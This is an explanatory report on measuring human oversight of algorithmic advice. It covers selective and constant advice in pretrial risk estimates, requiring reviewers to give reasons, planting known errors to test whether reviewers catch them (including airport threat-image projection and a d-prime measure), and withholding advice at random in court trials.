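If a person estimates a defendant's risk at 30 percent and the defendant then obeys the rules, the estimate has an error of 0.3, a linear score of 0.7 and a quadratic score of 0.91.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score | Advice adopted exactly |
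|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| In a random share of cases, about a third | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the software expected it to help (37% of cases) | 0.622 | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72% |

The last column leaves out cases where the person and the algorithm already agreed. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 and 0.80.

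Selective advice did better than constant advice on both scores, though only slightly on the quadratic score. Everyone who received advice made their own estimate first, so that step cannot explain the difference. Choosing the right cases mattered, because advice in randomly chosen cases did no better than constant advice.

Constant advice also changed how people judged before they saw it. Over the 50 cases, their first estimates came to resemble the algorithm's more closely than any other group's did. The algorithm never predicted zero risk. People without advice predicted it 10.5 percent of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their predictions in general. People with constant advice almost stopped predicting zero, while those with selective advice still did so 11 percent of the time. Asking reviewers for their own judgment first may therefore become less protective as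 they learn to predict the system's recommendations.

When software gives advice selectively, reviewers may be unusually likely to accept a bad recommendation that it lets through. People adopted selective advice more than twice as often as constant advice. Those who received advice at random also adopted it 68 percent of the time, even though the timing was unrelated to its quality. Within that group, people who happened to see advice less often were more likely to follow it. Selective advice improves decisions by moving much of the checking from the reviewer to the software.

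Selective advice also changed the kind of mistakes people made. With a 30 percent risk as the dividing line, people given selective advice wrongly classed fewer law-abiding defendants as high-risk (23 percent, compared with 38 percent under constant advice), but they classed more of those who broke their release terms as low-risk (51 percent, compared with 42 percent). A court worried mainly about new crimes might therefore prefer constant advice.

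When an AI withholds advice on some decisions, the effect on acceptance of its later advice may depend on the reviewer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions. For half the participants, the AI withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random. Everyone then received advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, having advice withheld earlier raised acceptance of the later advice from 38 to 53 percent. Among the others, acceptance was 68 percent if advice had been withheld and 73 percent if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

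Because the advice in this experiment was always sound, the experiment cannot show whether silence helps people notice errors. When the AI stayed silent for the other group, it recommended a second good option to the comparison group, even if they had already chosen a good one. This extra advice may have annoyed them, which could explain some of the difference among self-rated experts.

### Reasons for following as well as departing

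Agreeing with a recommendation is less work than overriding it when only overrides need an explanation, as in Poland's job centers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers to document their reasons whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. These steps would remove the extra effort of overriding and make it harder to approve a recommendation without reading the file.

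No published study appears to have tested requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with a recommendation as well as when they override it. The evidence from Kentucky and Alabama covers only requirements to explain or justify a departure. A trial could randomly assign offices to require reasons for overrides only, for every decision or for none, and compare how many wrong recommendations each group corrected and how many right ones it reversed.

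Asking reviewers to explain why they agree with a recommendation might strengthen anchoring by leading them to look for facts that support the recommended number. Asking them for the best argument against the recommendation might avoid this, but that also needs testing.

Requiring reviewers to explain every decision could create a lot of paperwork. Polish caseworkers changed fewer than 4 percent of profiles, so they would have had to write at least 25 times as many explanations as if they had explained only their changes. Busy staff would probably copy stock phrases or let an AI write them. An office could instead require full reasons for a random tenth of the decisions that agree with the AI, as long as reviewers learned which cases were sampled only after deciding.

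### Planting known errors

None of these remedies measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, but an organization can test this by planting some. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist for the EU's AI Act. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about the risk of trusting the system too much, while a practical test would measure whether the overseer detects and overrides bad outputs.

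Suppose an office plants 50 wrong recommendations and its reviewers correct 30. The estimate of their corrective power is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

or roughly 46 to 74 percent. To narrow this to 5 points either way, the office would need about 370 planted errors.

Repeating the test can reveal a decline if the errors are new but equally difficult. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors the first time and 20 of 50 a year later, the estimated fall would be 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 39, just enough to conclude that they had become worse. A fall from 30 to 25 could easily be chance. The office would need nearly 400 planted errors in each round to have a good chance of detecting a true decline from 60 to 50 percent.

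The test must also include correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest a standard measure that accounts for false alarms:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct items rejected)

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and rejects 10 percent of correct items has a *d*′ of about 1.5. Another who catches 80 percent but rejects 24 percent has the same *d*′. The second reviewer is more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong.

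The same measure can help to detect deference. If a person and a tool each contribute separate evidence, and the tool gives a graded score rather than a simple pass or fail, their combined performance should satisfy

*d*′<sub>together</sub>² = *d*′<sub>person</sub>² + *d*′<sub>tool</sub>²

A person who scores 1.5 alone and a tool that scores 2.0 should reach 2.5 together. If they reach only 2.0, the person adds nothing, either because she defers to the tool or because both miss the same errors.

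Airports have used planted threats for years. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the pictures of 1–4 percent of passengers' bags. When a screener flags a threat, the software immediately reveals whether it was planted. The practice partly remedies a weakness in human review, which is that people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Distinguishing good screeners from weak ones with modest reliability took about 100 images per screener, and more once most screeners were catching over 90 percent of the planted threats.

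The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who caught more planted images were more likely to catch the real items, which is good evidence that planted errors measure a real ability. However, screeners caught only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so the planted-image results overstated how safe the checkpoint was.

One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged about a third to contain visible flaws or unlikely scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If reviewers can recognize planted errors, the test result can be misleading. Suppose they recognize 20 of 50 planted errors as fakes and correct them all, but catch only 10 of the other 30. The office records a catch rate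 of 60 percent, although its reviewers catch only a third of the errors they take to be real. If a year later they recognize and correct 25 but catch only 5 of the other 25, the recorded rate is still 60 percent, even though the rate for errors they take to be real has fallen from 33 to 20 percent.

The airport screeners may also have come to recognize the planted images. The share they caught rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year, so many stayed in use for a long time.

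Planting errors is riskier in court than at an airport, where the fake gun disappears from the screen and the passenger never notices. If a judge missed a false conviction planted in a real defendant's file, it could lengthen the prison sentence. Courts could use invented cases in training, as the anchoring experiments did, but judges would know they were being tested. Courts would also have to plant errors that have a clear right answer, such as a miscalculated guideline range, so they could learn little about whether judges recognize a range that is correctly calculated but unjust.

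### Withholding advice at random

An organization can test whether reviewers correct errors by planting wrong AI recommendations and counting how many the reviewers overrule. To measure how much the recommendations change decisions, it can withhold them in a random share of cases and compare the decisions with those in the other cases. A Wisconsin court did this with a pretrial risk score in a trial that Imai and colleagues analyzed.

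Withholding advice in some cases can also weaken the feedback loop in tools that learn from past sentences, but how much depends on how the developer uses those cases. If a court hears 2,000 similar cases a year and withholds advice in 5 percent, the developer gets 100 sentences that judges chose without it. Retraining on these together with the other 1,900 would help only a little. In the earlier model with *w* at 0.9, an outdated recommendation would get halfway to the judges' own view in four to five rounds of retraining instead of six to seven. If the developer retrained on the 100 cases without advice alone, the recommendation would reach that view in one round, apart from sampling error.

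Withholding advice in some cases may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who saw advice in a random third of cases had the same linear score as people who always saw it, and a quadratic score only 0.015 lower. But the system can still influence decisions made without advice, since people who often see its output may learn to imitate it. Comparing decisions made with and without advice could also mislead if people respond differently to advice they see only sometimes. The response was weaker in Raji and Liu's first model and stronger in Noti and Chen's experiment.

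To avoid such problems, Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose that some reviewers always have advice, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Suppose the groups decide correctly at these rates:

| Reviewer's experience | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had advice | 80% |
| Has advice for the first time | 88% |
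| Has had advice all year | 83% |
| Had advice all year, then lost it | 74% |

Advice initially improves reviewers' performance by 8 points, but the gain falls to 3 as they get used to it. Reviewers who lose the advice do 6 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that they have lost some skill. A trial that compared only reviewers who never had advice with those used to it would show a modest benefit but not the harm. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with changes in reviewers' behavior over time.

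Cases without AI advice also give reviewers practice. Gan and Gan suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, similar to the minimum number of shifts that nuclear reactor operators in the United States must work every quarter to keep their licenses active.

One objection to randomly withholding scores from judges is that chance should not affect how long someone spends in jail. Two people with the same record could receive different decisions because one case number was even and the other odd. A defendant could complain that the judge never saw a score that supported release, and crime victims could make the same complaint about a score that supported detention. Defendants might also have no way to opt out.

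These objections are strongest when there is already good evidence that the advice helps. When nobody knows whether it does, neither group in a trial is at a known disadvantage. Giving an untested score to every judge is also an experiment, and it produces less evidence than a trial. A court could still reduce the unfairness by introducing a new tool in some courtrooms before others, publishing the trial's rules in advance, and stopping early if one group fared clearly worse.

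The legal obstacle is more basic for federal sentencing guidelines, because a sentence imposed without calculating the range would be open to a successful appeal. Bennett dismisses a proposal to drop the calculation as unrealistic because it would need action from both the Supreme Court and Congress. But if he is right that judges may prepare in any order, a court could randomize the order. Half of the presentence reports would give the range near the beginning. The other half would give it at the end, and the judge would write down a tentative sentence before reading it. Every defendant would get the full legal procedure, and comparing the two groups' average sentences would show whether seeing the range first matters.
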